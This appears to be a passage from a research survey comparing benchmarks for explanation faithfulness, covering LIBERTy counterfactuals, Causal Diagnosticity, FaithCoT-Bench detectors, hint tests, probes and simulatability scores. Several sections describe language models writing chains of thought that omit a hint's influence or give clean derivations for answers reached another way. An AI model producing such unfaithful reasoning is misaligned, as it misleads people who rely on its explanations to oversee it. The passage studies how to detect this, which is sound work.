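1. Draw the concepts. The applicant is a woman (0), Hispanic (1) and aged 33 to 44 (1). If the noise is 0.6, the sum is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 = 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. Work experience is round(0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise). With a noise of 0.5 this is 1.3, which rounds to 1, or 6 to 10 years.
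2. Draw a *persona* and a *template*. The persona consists of a few facts about the applicant, such as the reason for choosing the career. The template is an outline based on a real personal statement.
3. Have GPT-4o write the statement from the concepts, persona and template at temperature zero, so that it always picks the most probable next token.
4. Change gender to male (1) and keep all the noise values. Education becomes 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 = 1.8, which rounds to 2, a master's degree. Work experience rises to 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. The other concepts that depend on these two may change as well.
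5. Have GPT-4o write a new statement from the new values, with the same persona and template and again at temperature zero.

GPT-4o receives the values but not the graph or the equations. It generates text at temperature zero, without random sampling, so that the two statements don't differ by chance as well as because of the concept. This alone would always give the same, rather generic text for a given set of values, so the personas and templates add variety.

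The three datasets are:

| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts that can change | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with the personnel department | No violence, verbal violence or physical violence | 7, including gender, race, department and seniority | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 7 symptoms | 932 | 311 |
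| CV screening | A personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 8, including gender, race, education and work experience | 998 | 313 |

A pair is an original text and one counterfactual. Each dataset also has 1,500 texts for the models being explained and 500 for training the explanation methods, all without counterfactuals.

### Error distance and order-faithfulness

Let *f*(*x*) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes for text *x*, and let *x*′ be the counterfactual. The *individual causal concept effect* is the difference:

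ICaCE = *f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)

This is the reference for a local explanation. The reference for a global explanation is the *causal concept effect* (CaCE), which averages the difference over many texts.

Suppose a model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended". With a higher degree, the probabilities are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. With volunteering added instead, they are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares the effects of these two changes with a hypothetical explanation method's estimates.

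| Change | | Not recommended | Potential hire | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher degree | True effect | −0.3 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| | Explanation | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Volunteering | True effect | −0.1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| | Explanation | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

*Error distance* is the average of three distances between the true and estimated effects, which Abraham and colleagues had used separately. The first is the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the two lists of numbers, treated as vectors. The second, cosine distance, compares only their directions, and the third compares only their lengths. For the higher degree, the distances are 0.14, 0.07 and 0, which average 0.07. For volunteering, the estimate has the right direction but is twice as large as the true effect, so the distances are 0.14, 0 and 0.14, which average 0.09. The method's error distance, averaged over both changes, is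 0.08.

*Order-faithfulness* measures whether the explanation ranks the two changes correctly. Subtracting the effect of volunteering from that of the degree gives −0.2, +0.1 and +0.1 for the true effects, and −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1 for the explanation. The signs agree for two of the three classes, so the score is 0.67. The explanation wrongly implies that volunteering raises "recommended" more than the degree does.

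Gat and colleagues proposed correct ranking as a necessary condition for faithfulness, and Toker and colleagues turned it into a score. Order-faithfulness suits methods whose scores have an arbitrary scale, because multiplying every estimate in the table by ten would make the error distance much worse but leave order-faithfulness at 0.67. LIBERTy's results don't include a random baseline, but random estimates would get an order-faithfulness of about 0.5 if ties are rare, because each sign would be right about half the time.

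### Local results

Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five models. They fine-tuned three of the models for each task: DeBERTa, T5 and a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The other two, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o, received only a prompt. Seven of the methods can explain single texts:

| Method | How it estimates the effect of a change | Error distance (lower is better) | Order-faithfulness (higher is better) |
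|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts with an encoder fine-tuned on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar probabilities for the other concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted values for the other concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds similar texts with a general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds similar texts with an encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
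| Generation | Has Gemini 1.5 Pro edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's internal vectors | 0.65 | 0.46 |

An encoder turns a text into a vector, so that texts with similar vectors can count as similar. The matching methods average the model's predictions over the three best matches that have the new concept value. LEACE makes sense only for concepts that can be absent, so Toker and colleagues ran it only on the disease data, with the three fine-tuned models.

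Generation and LEACE ordered the effects about as well as random estimates would. Matching did better, but FT Match's lead depends heavily on the model it explains. Its encoder is a DeBERTa model trained on the same task, and it explains DeBERTa best, with an error of 0.16 and an order-faithfulness of 0.88. For GPT-4o, it does only slightly better than ConVecs, with an error of 0.48 compared with 0.52 and an order-faithfulness of 0.70 compared with 0.68. Part of its success therefore probably comes from using an encoder that resembles the explained model.

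Generation usually did poorly, but for GPT-4o on CVs it had the lowest error of any method (0.43, against 0.50 for FT Match). FT Match still ordered the effects slightly better. The newest of the five models date from 2024, so FT Match's lead may not carry over to current ones, especially since it was small for both models that received only a prompt.

### Global results

The global explanations in LIBERTy rank the concepts by importance. For the reference ranking, Toker and colleagues added up the absolute average effects on all classes and averaged the totals over a concept's possible changes. Global order-faithfulness is the share of concept pairs that an explanation puts in the right order, so a random ranking would again get about 0.5. The averages over the models are:

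| Method | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| ConVecs | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Approx | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Generation | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| LEACE | not tested | 0.62 | not tested |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.45 |

The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, represents each concept as a direction in the model's internal vectors and divides the credit for the model's performance among the concepts. Its rankings were worse than random on all three datasets.

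FT Match again ranks first, but by a small margin. Seven concepts make 21 pairs, so one pair accounts for about 0.05 of the score, which is more than the gap between FT Match and ConVecs on any dataset. For GPT-4o on CVs, FT Match had the lowest score of the six methods tested (0.64, against 0.75 to 0.79 for the others). The three concepts with the largest true effects in that case were work experience, education and race. FT Match and generation both ranked the first two in the top three, but FT Match included age instead of race, and generation included socioeconomic status. Anyone who used either explanation to check the model for racial bias could have missed it.

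The result for generation also limits where a theorem by Gat and colleagues applies. They proved that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always rank average effects correctly, because such counterfactuals give the same average prediction as the true intervention. Gemini's edits ordered only 48% of concept pairs correctly on the disease data, so they evidently did not meet that condition.

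### Why the two benchmarks disagree

On CEBaB, generated counterfactuals had about half the error of matching, but on LIBERTy most matching methods beat them. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference counterfactuals were made. CEBaB's crowdworkers edited the text as little as possible, and a language model does the same, so its edits can score well by resembling theirs. LIBERTy's reference counterfactuals come from the equations, which a model editing the text has no access to. Texts found by matching come from the same process as those references.

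Some of Gat and colleagues' results fit this account. Their best generator on CEBaB, with an error of 0.28, was a small T5 model trained on CEBaB's own human edits. They also built a dataset about people's stances on topics such as abortion and reported similar patterns there. Its reference counterfactuals were also edits, written by GPT-4.

The benchmarks also measure different effects. CEBaB's editors changed one concept and kept the others fixed. LIBERTy also changes whatever the concept influences, so it measures the *total effect*. In the CV graph, gender affects an applicant's quality only through education and the concepts it influences. A model that ignored every name and pronoun could still show an effect of gender in LIBERTy, because the male version of an applicant may have a higher degree. Someone checking a screening model for discrimination would also want the *direct effect*,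 the change in the prediction when gender alone changes.

However, this difference cannot be the whole explanation. In the disease data, five of the seven symptoms don't influence any other symptom, so editing one of them should change the same thing as the reference does. Yet generation had an error of 0.67 there, worse than on the other two datasets. Approx also ignores the graph, because it keeps all the other concepts the same where it can, but its overall error was still lower than generation's.

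The two studies differ in other ways that could matter. LIBERTy's texts are much longer, and its edits came from Gemini instead of ChatGPT. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts for generation and chose one that lists the concepts to keep fixed and those that may change. They describe it as the best, but another prompt had a slightly lower error in their results (0.54 against 0.57). The difference is probably too small to put generation ahead.

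Matching with an encoder trained on the label also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. Its error on CEBaB was 0.66, the same as for random matching, but it ranked first on LIBERTy. The argument about human editing doesn't obviously explain this. That argument could be tested more directly by having people write counterfactuals for LIBERTy's texts and scoring the same methods against both these and the existing counterfactuals.

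### How far to trust a "silver" reference

Toker and colleagues call their counterfactuals "silver". They are exact for the process defined by the equations, personas, templates and GPT-4o, but that process and the texts are artificial. Thirteen annotators checked a sample and rated the texts as fluent and the pairs as plausible (4.4 out of 5 on average). They found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts overall, but only 85% in the CVs. When GPT-4o leaves out a value, the change in the text may have little to do with the change in that concept.

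GPT-4o may also add details that the original text lacks. In one published CV example, only the applicant's socioeconomic status changes, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams. If a screening model rewards leadership, LIBERTy counts the reward as an effect of socioeconomic status. This is correct by Toker and colleagues' definition, since GPT-4o is part of the process, but it makes the reference a less reliable measure of the concept's own effect. CEBaB's human editors had instructions to avoid such changes.

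The causal graphs are partly invented. Toker and colleagues adapted the one for workplace violence from a study of nurses in Minnesota and based the other two loosely on real statistics. The equations are crude. In the CV data, for example, race is coded as 0 (Black), 1 (Hispanic), 2 (White) or 3 (Asian), and each step adds 0.4 to education before rounding. Toker and colleagues argue that the graphs don't need to match the world, because the benchmark measures how a model responds to the texts it receives. This is a good defence of the measured effect for any given pair, but the equations also determine which other concepts change along with the chosen one. Different equations would therefore produce different pairs and perhaps a different ranking of methods.

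The artificial texts are a bigger problem for conclusions about the models themselves. Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary models are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of training meant to reduce bias. They measure sensitivity as the sum of the absolute changes in class probabilities. GPT-4o, the only proprietary model they tested, was less sensitive than the three fine-tuned models to gender and age in CVs. But it was also less sensitive to education and certificates, so its low sensitivity was not specific to demographics. In the interviews with nurses, it was the most sensitive of the five models to race.

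## Written explanations labelled faithful or unfaithful in Causal Diagnosticity and FaithCoT-Bench

An experimenter can check a concept's score against a measured effect, but a written explanation contains no number to check. Written explanations come in two forms. A *post-hoc explanation* follows the answer, usually because someone has asked the model to justify it. A *chain of thought* is a series of reasoning steps that the model writes before it answers. These steps become part of the model's input, so unlike a post-hoc explanation, they can influence the answer.

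Researchers have proposed many ways to measure whether written explanations are faithful, and two benchmarks test these measures. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) presented Causal Diagnosticity, which checks whether a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors that label a single chain of thought as faithful or unfaithful, comparing their labels with those of human annotators. Neither benchmark ranks methods of producing explanations.

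### How the metrics work

Most of the metrics date from 2023. Atanasova and others trained a separate model to insert words that would change an answer, then checked whether the explanation mentioned them. Zaman and Srivastava make these *counterfactual edits* more simply, by inserting a random adjective or adverb. If adding "crowded" before "beach" changes the answer and the explanation doesn't mention crowds, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

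Lanham and others altered the chain of thought itself. Suppose pens cost €2 for a pack of three, and someone asks a model what 12 pens cost. The model writes "Twelve pens make four packs. Each pack costs €2. Four times two is eight" and answers €8. There are four ways to alter this text:

- *Early answering* cuts off the end, here the last sentence, and makes the model answer at once.
- *Adding mistakes* changes a detail, such as "four packs" to "five packs".
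- *Filler tokens* replaces the whole text with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the text but keeps its meaning.

With the first three, a changed answer is evidence that the model was using the text. With paraphrasing, the answer should stay the same, because a faithful explanation shouldn't depend on its exact wording. The tests originally gave only a yes or no. Zaman and Srivastava turned them into scores, using the probability of the original answer before (*p*) and after (*p*′) the change:

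- early answering, adding mistakes and filler tokens: |*p* − *p*′|
- paraphrasing: 1 − |*p* − *p*′|

If the probability of €8 falls from 0.95 to 0.60 without the last sentence, the early answering score is 0.35. If it falls only to 0.93 after paraphrasing, the paraphrasing score is 0.98.

*CC-SHAP*, by Parcalabescu and Frank, uses SHAP to estimate how much each input word contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of contributions are. If "12" contributes a lot to the answer but hardly at all to the explanation, the score is lower.

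Another common test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C but its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the chain of thought as unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues against treating a chain of thought as a sufficient explanation without further checks. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) replies that most claims of unfaithfulness rest on hint tests, which confuse an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one.

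On three small Llama and Gemma models, the hint test labelled at least 80% of the chains of thought unfaithful. But other metrics classed many of the same texts as faithful. The filler-token metric did so for up to 60% of them, depending on the model and hint. A metric that makes the model unlearn one reasoning step at a time classed as faithful at least half of those it could assess for Llama 3.2. This metric is lenient, because it counts a text as faithful if even one step affects the answer.

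Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many chains of thought for each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 attempts almost 90% of the time. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares. The professor hint result shows that the model can report the hint's influence, but that doesn't help a reader who sees a single chain of thought that omits it.

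### Pairs made by editing a model's knowledge

Causal Diagnosticity gets explanations of known faithfulness by changing the facts stored in a model. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", Zaman and Srivastava edit one copy of a model to store the claim that Rihanna is a researcher and another to store the claim that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

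They built four tasks in this way:

| Task | Example question | Version A | Version B | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ... | Paris is the capital of France | Paris is only a city in France | France |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | Grapes and kiwifruit are fruits | Countertops and kiwifruit are fruits | 2 |
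| Multi-step reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar? | Genghis Khan had 7 children | He had 11 children | Yes |

The main experiments edit the model by putting the new fact in the prompt. A second method, MEMIT, changes the model's weights instead. Models often failed to mention the edited fact in their own explanations, so Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations from templates and had GPT-4o write those for multi-step reasoning.

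*Diagnosticity* is the chance that a metric *F* gives the faithful explanation *u* a higher score than the unfaithful explanation *v*. Over a set *Z* of pairs, this is:

*D*(*F*) = (number of pairs with *F*(*u*) > *F*(*v*)) / |*Z*|

A metric that assigned scores at random would get 0.5, provided there were no ties.

### Which metrics beat 0.5

The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and then Gemma 2 (9 billion), both from 2024.

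| Metric | Fact checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Post-hoc explanations* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual edits | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| *Chains of thought* | | | | |
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
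| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Paraphrasing was the most reliable metric, scoring above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly so in five. No metric was significantly better than chance on multi-step reasoning, but that task has only 200 questions, so a score would have to reach about 0.56 to be significant.

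The scores near zero look worse than they are because the formula counts every tie as a failure. Simulatability (here, whether a small model predicts the answer better with the explanation than without it) and counterfactual edits give coarse verdicts, so the two explanations in a pair usually tie. Suppose a metric ties on 90% of pairs, is right on 8% and wrong on 2%. Its diagnosticity is 0.08, even though it is right on 80% of the pairs it distinguishes. If ties counted as half, it would get 0.53. The same problem affects Zaman and Srivastava's finding that continuous scores are better than yes-or-no verdicts. On fact checking, the switch raised the filler tokens metric's diagnosticity from 0.008 to 0.824 for Qwen, but much of such a gain must come from breaking ties.

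The 0.824 also depends on the model and the editing method. The same metric scored 0.280 for Gemma on the same task, and Qwen's score fell to 0.459 when MEMIT put the facts into its weights instead of the prompt. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two editing methods' results on fact checking, which suggests that the choice of method matters little, but two of the eight results are close to zero under both methods and produce most of this correlation. Without those two, the correlation is about −0.4.

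Some of the pairs may also have the wrong labels. To check the edits, Zaman and Srivastava tested whether the edited model found the faithful explanation more probable than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact checking, but less than half the time on analogies, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well. In the analogy task, the faithful explanation also always uses the word "city" and the unfaithful one "capital". A metric that gives higher scores to one of these wordings could land far above or below 0.5, so CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma is weak evidence in its favour, especially since it scored 0.318 for Qwen.

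Using larger models did not consistently raise scores. Across Qwen models of 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters, the score for paraphrasing rose from 0.741 to 0.936 on object counting but fell from 0.711 to 0.396 on analogies.

### How FaithCoT-Bench labels a chain of thought

The explanations in Causal Diagnosticity are short and mostly artificial. FaithCoT-Bench uses unedited chains of thought from models, so its reference labels have to come from people.

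Shen and colleagues took 100 questions each from LogiQA (logic puzzles from a Chinese civil service exam), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra word problems). They added 78 biomedical questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. The paper's analysis covers 1,183 *traces*, each a chain of thought with its answer:

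| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Two experts on language-model reasoning labelled the traces. Under their instructions, a trace with errors can still be faithful if it shows how the model reasoned. They could label a trace unfaithful for two main reasons. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the steps justify an answer the model had already chosen. In a *spurious reasoning chain*, the steps don't really connect to the question or the answer. Each reason covers four specific signs. The most common signs were skipping a necessary step (24% of unfaithful traces) and arguing at length for the chosen option while neglecting the others (20%).

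The annotators first worked separately, then discussed cases where they disagreed or felt unsure. Finally, they checked each other's labels and discarded any case they could not agree on. Cohen's κ ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 across datasets. These values measure agreement after the discussions, so they don't measure how often two people would independently reach the same verdict.

### Detectors against annotators

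Shen and colleagues tested nine detectors and two baselines. Five detectors alter the reasoning or the answer options and measure the effect on the answer. Two use the model's token probabilities. *Answer tracing* tracks the probability of the final answer through the steps, and *information gain* measures how much the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the text. The other two have a stronger language model judge either each step (Step-Judge) or the whole text (Faithful-Judge). The table shows the F1 for finding unfaithful traces, averaged with equal weight over the 16 combinations of model and dataset.

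| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Faithful-Judge | 0.62 |
| Step-Judge | 0.55 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.45 |
| Early answering | 0.41 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.40 |
| Removing steps | 0.36 |
| Shuffling the answer options | 0.34 |
| Random guessing | 0.32 |

Methods that need token probabilities ran only on Llama and Qwen. On those models, answer tracing averaged 0.47 and information gain 0.38, compared with 0.40 for random guessing.

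F1 overstates how well a detector works when it flags too many traces. About a third of the traces are unfaithful, so a detector that flagged every one would get an F1 of about 0.50 on the whole dataset. Answer tracing, for example, has a respectable average F1, but its agreement with the annotators was below chance (a negative κ) in seven of eight cases.

The judges lead partly because they see the same text as the annotators, and the published judging prompt defines unfaithfulness in much the same way as the annotators' instructions. Faithful-Judge did worse on the two closed models. On TruthfulQA, its F1 was 0.76 for Qwen but 0.53 for GPT-4o mini and 0.51 for Gemini. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing unfaithful explanations. F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, as they were for these two models, which may account for part of the drop.

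### What annotators cannot see

The annotators read the text but had no access to the computation behind it. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable and use visible signs as a substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg warned against this practice when they excluded human judgement from tests of faithfulness. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) repeats the objection for current models, describing such judgements as possibly "methodologically unsound".

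The signs annotators use to judge faithfulness can mislead in both directions. A model may leave a step out of its explanation because it also skipped that step in its computation, in which case the gap accurately reflects the computation. A model can also reach its answer for a hidden reason but write a flawless derivation. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out either error, because they can share the same wrong assumption.

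The evidence for a label can be weak. In one published example, a model is asked what "coma" originally stood for. It traces the word to the Greek for deep sleep, concludes that it was never an abbreviation, and chooses the correct option. The annotators labelled this unfaithful for overturning earlier reasoning without explanation, although nothing in the text obviously does so. In another example, the recorded reason is that the text "seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

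It is safer to treat the labels as expert opinion on whether a text looks like honest reasoning. This matters for detectors that look inside the model. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares a graph of the model's internal computation with a graph of the written steps. It reports the best results so far on FaithCoT-Bench, but it scores its detector against the human labels, so the detector would lose points for finding a real mismatch that the annotators couldn't see.

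*SIFT* (2026) proposes testing detectors with edited examples instead. A detector's verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves faithfulness and change after one that reverses it. The test still needs a reliable reference, because someone must first establish whether each edit preserves or reverses faithfulness.

### Detection when the answer is wrong

Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, reanalysed FaithCoT-Bench and found that much of what detectors pick up is whether the answer is correct. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a random unfaithful trace gets a higher suspicion score than a random faithful one. As with diagnosticity, random scoring gives 0.5. Flagging every wrong answer gave 0.696, though this is not a usable detector because it requires the correct answers. No metric beat that score, and only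 a language-model judge, GPT-4o mini, did better, with 0.782 on the full set of labelled traces.

They then separated wrong answers from correct ones, so that correctness could no longer help:

| Signal | Wrong answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removing steps, scored as intended | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Change in answer probabilities from step to step (reversed) | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Steps that don't follow from earlier text | 0.541 | 0.626 |
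| Language-model judge | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The metric rows cover 633 traces from Llama and Qwen, and the judge row covers 1,303 traces from all four models. On wrong answers, no metric was detectably better than chance, though a small effect can't be ruled out. The judge also did worse on wrong answers than on correct ones. On correct answers, the signal from unsupported steps came largely from length, since counting the steps alone gave 0.622.

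The step-removal metric did worse than chance on correct answers. It deletes one step at a time and averages the change in the answer's probability, and a larger change is taken to mean a more faithful text. The average change was 0.230 for correct traces that people labelled faithful but 0.405 for those they labelled post-hoc. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model able to solve a problem can work out the missing step again. In the example with the pens, a capable model would still answer €8 without the sentence about packs, so its faithful explanation would get a low score.

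They conclude that the metric measures how closely the answer depends on the text, and that researchers shouldn't use it as a reference for faithfulness without checking it against human labels. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second relies too much on the labels, because annotators cannot see whether the text influenced the answer. The reversal shows that the metric and the annotators measure different things, but it doesn't show which comes closer to measuring faithfulness.

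The labels have also changed. The release that Angdembay and colleagues analysed has 1,303 fully labelled traces. It has 107 unfaithful traces with correct answers, compared with 185 in the original paper, and 69% of its unfaithful traces have wrong answers, compared with 52% in the paper. The codes for correct and wrong answers were also swapped in the documentation until the maintainers fixed them in July 2026. Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators probably knew which answers were correct, which could have influenced their verdicts.

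### Constructed and human-labelled unfaithfulness

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often produce unfaithful explanations on purpose. Angdembay and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with human-labelled explanations. In the *instructed* version, they gave a model the correct answer to a maths problem and told it to write a convincing derivation. In the *hint-induced* version, they took problems the model had got wrong and added "I think the answer is ..., but I'm not sure", with the correct answer filled in. They kept a trace if the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. This gave 185 traces for Llama and 70 for Qwen.

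One of these traces shows the problem for annotators. Llama answers an algebra question with E, but when given a hint towards B, it writes a clean derivation of B that looks just like genuine reasoning.

To compare the kinds of unfaithfulness, Angdembay and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take a model's internal vectors as input. A probe trained on one kind should also detect another if the model represents the two similarly. The probes distinguished instructed texts from genuine ones in all seven models, with an AUROC of up to 0.81. But for Llama, probes trained on instructed texts had an average AUROC of 0.431 on human-labelled traces with wrong answers and 0.557 on those with correct answers, neither significantly better than chance. A detector could therefore do well on instructed examples and still miss traces that people label unfaithful.

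Probes trained on Llama's hint-induced traces carried over to the human-labelled traces with wrong answers, with an average of 0.616 (*p* = 0.017). A probe given only the questions did not, so problem difficulty is unlikely to explain the result. This is some evidence that the human labels reflect more than style, but the effect is small. Qwen showed no effect on the same maths problems and a weak one in an exploratory test with logic puzzles.

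The hint-induced labels are not certain either. When Angdembay and colleagues gave Llama the same problems again without a hint, it solved 59% of them. Some of the switches may therefore have come from random sampling rather than the hint, and the derivations in those cases may have been genuine. On the 47 problems that Llama failed in two further attempts, the probe's average was about the same (0.596), but with so few cases the result was no longer significant.

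## Counterfactual simulatability, or predicting a model's answers from its explanation

In a prediction test, a *predictor*, either a person or a second language model, sees an input, the explained model's answer and its explanation, and guesses how the model will answer a changed input. The experimenter can check the guess by running the model on the changed input, so the test doesn't need human labels like those in FaithCoT-Bench. The score is usually the gain in accuracy over a predictor that sees everything except the explanation.

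### Leakage and the move to changed inputs

Early tests used the same input that the explanation was for, so the explanation could give the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, called this *leakage* and added that a predictor may also guess the answer from the input alone. They estimated that even when people wrote the explanations, a predictor could work out the answer from the explanation alone about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI.

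Their score, LAS, separates the explanations that leak from those that don't. In each group, it measures how much the explanation improves on the input alone, and then it averages the two gains with equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (gain in the leaking group + gain in the non-leaking group)

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the predictor is right 60 times from the input alone and 87 times with the explanation, a gain in accuracy of 0.30. For the other ten, it is right six times without the explanation and seven times with it, a gain of 0.10. LAS averages the two gains, giving 0.20, while the plain gain over all 100 is 0.28. A drawback of weighting the two groups equally is that if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half the score.

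Hase and colleagues used a T5 model as the predictor and found that explanations written to support a given answer scored higher than explanations written before the model had answered. The best method scored nearly as high as human explanations.

Asking about a different input makes leakage much less likely, because an explanation of one answer rarely states the answer to another question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied this idea to free-text explanations. If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The test checks whether the model gives that answer, even though the answer is wrong.

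Chen and colleagues had language models write follow-up questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. The questions with an implied answer give two scores:

- precision = the share of these questions on which the model gives the implied answer
- generality = 1 − the average similarity between two of these questions

Generality matters because an explanation can be precise just by being narrow. "Muslims do not eat pork" applies to fewer kinds of questions than "humans do not eat meat".

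In one example, GPT-4 said that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because most people in Morocco are Muslim and pork is uncommon there. When asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, it said no. Precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80% on questions with two possible answers, and it did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations. Precision can detect bad explanations, since it fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when Chen and colleagues made a model defend an answer it had rejected.

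The 80% is hard to interpret because there is no baseline, and a predictor might have guessed many of the answers without seeing an explanation. The annotators also agreed only moderately on what an explanation implied (κ of 0.50 on factual questions and 0.27 on a task about preferred replies). GPT-4 agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Later studies could take this as some support for using language models as predictors.

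### The normalised gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) combines changed inputs with the missing baseline. Six of its seven datasets are tables of records on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employee turnover, income and bank marketing. Each record becomes a short description with a question that has two possible answers, such as whether the patient has heart disease. The seventh dataset consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one of two groups.

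For the six tables, the changed input is another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two features. Earlier methods often changed one feature at a time and could produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five smaller or cheaper predictor models.

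When the baseline is high, little room remains for improvement, so they divide the gain by the largest gain possible. This gives the *normalised simulatability gain* (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen 3 0.6B, the smallest model, the predictors were right 65.73% of the time without the explanation and 69.51% with it. The explanation added 3.78 points out of a possible 34.27, so NSG is 3.78/34.27 = 11.03%, the lowest of the 18 results. The highest was 36.5%, for Gemma 3 4B, and GPT-5.2 reached 34.7%. Scores rose with size among the Qwen models, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend.

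NSG varied widely between datasets. It averaged 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the car dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let the car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved into the men when the sexes were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. The rate was 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B and about 6% to 9% for the proprietary models listed. The name is a little too strong, because the definition doesn't require any predictor to have been right before reading the explanation.

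It is also unclear how well the main result extends beyond tables. On a set of short stories designed to reveal social bias, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main experiment.

### Explanations borrowed from other models

Explanations might improve predictions of a model's answers only because any sensible explanation would help. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer.

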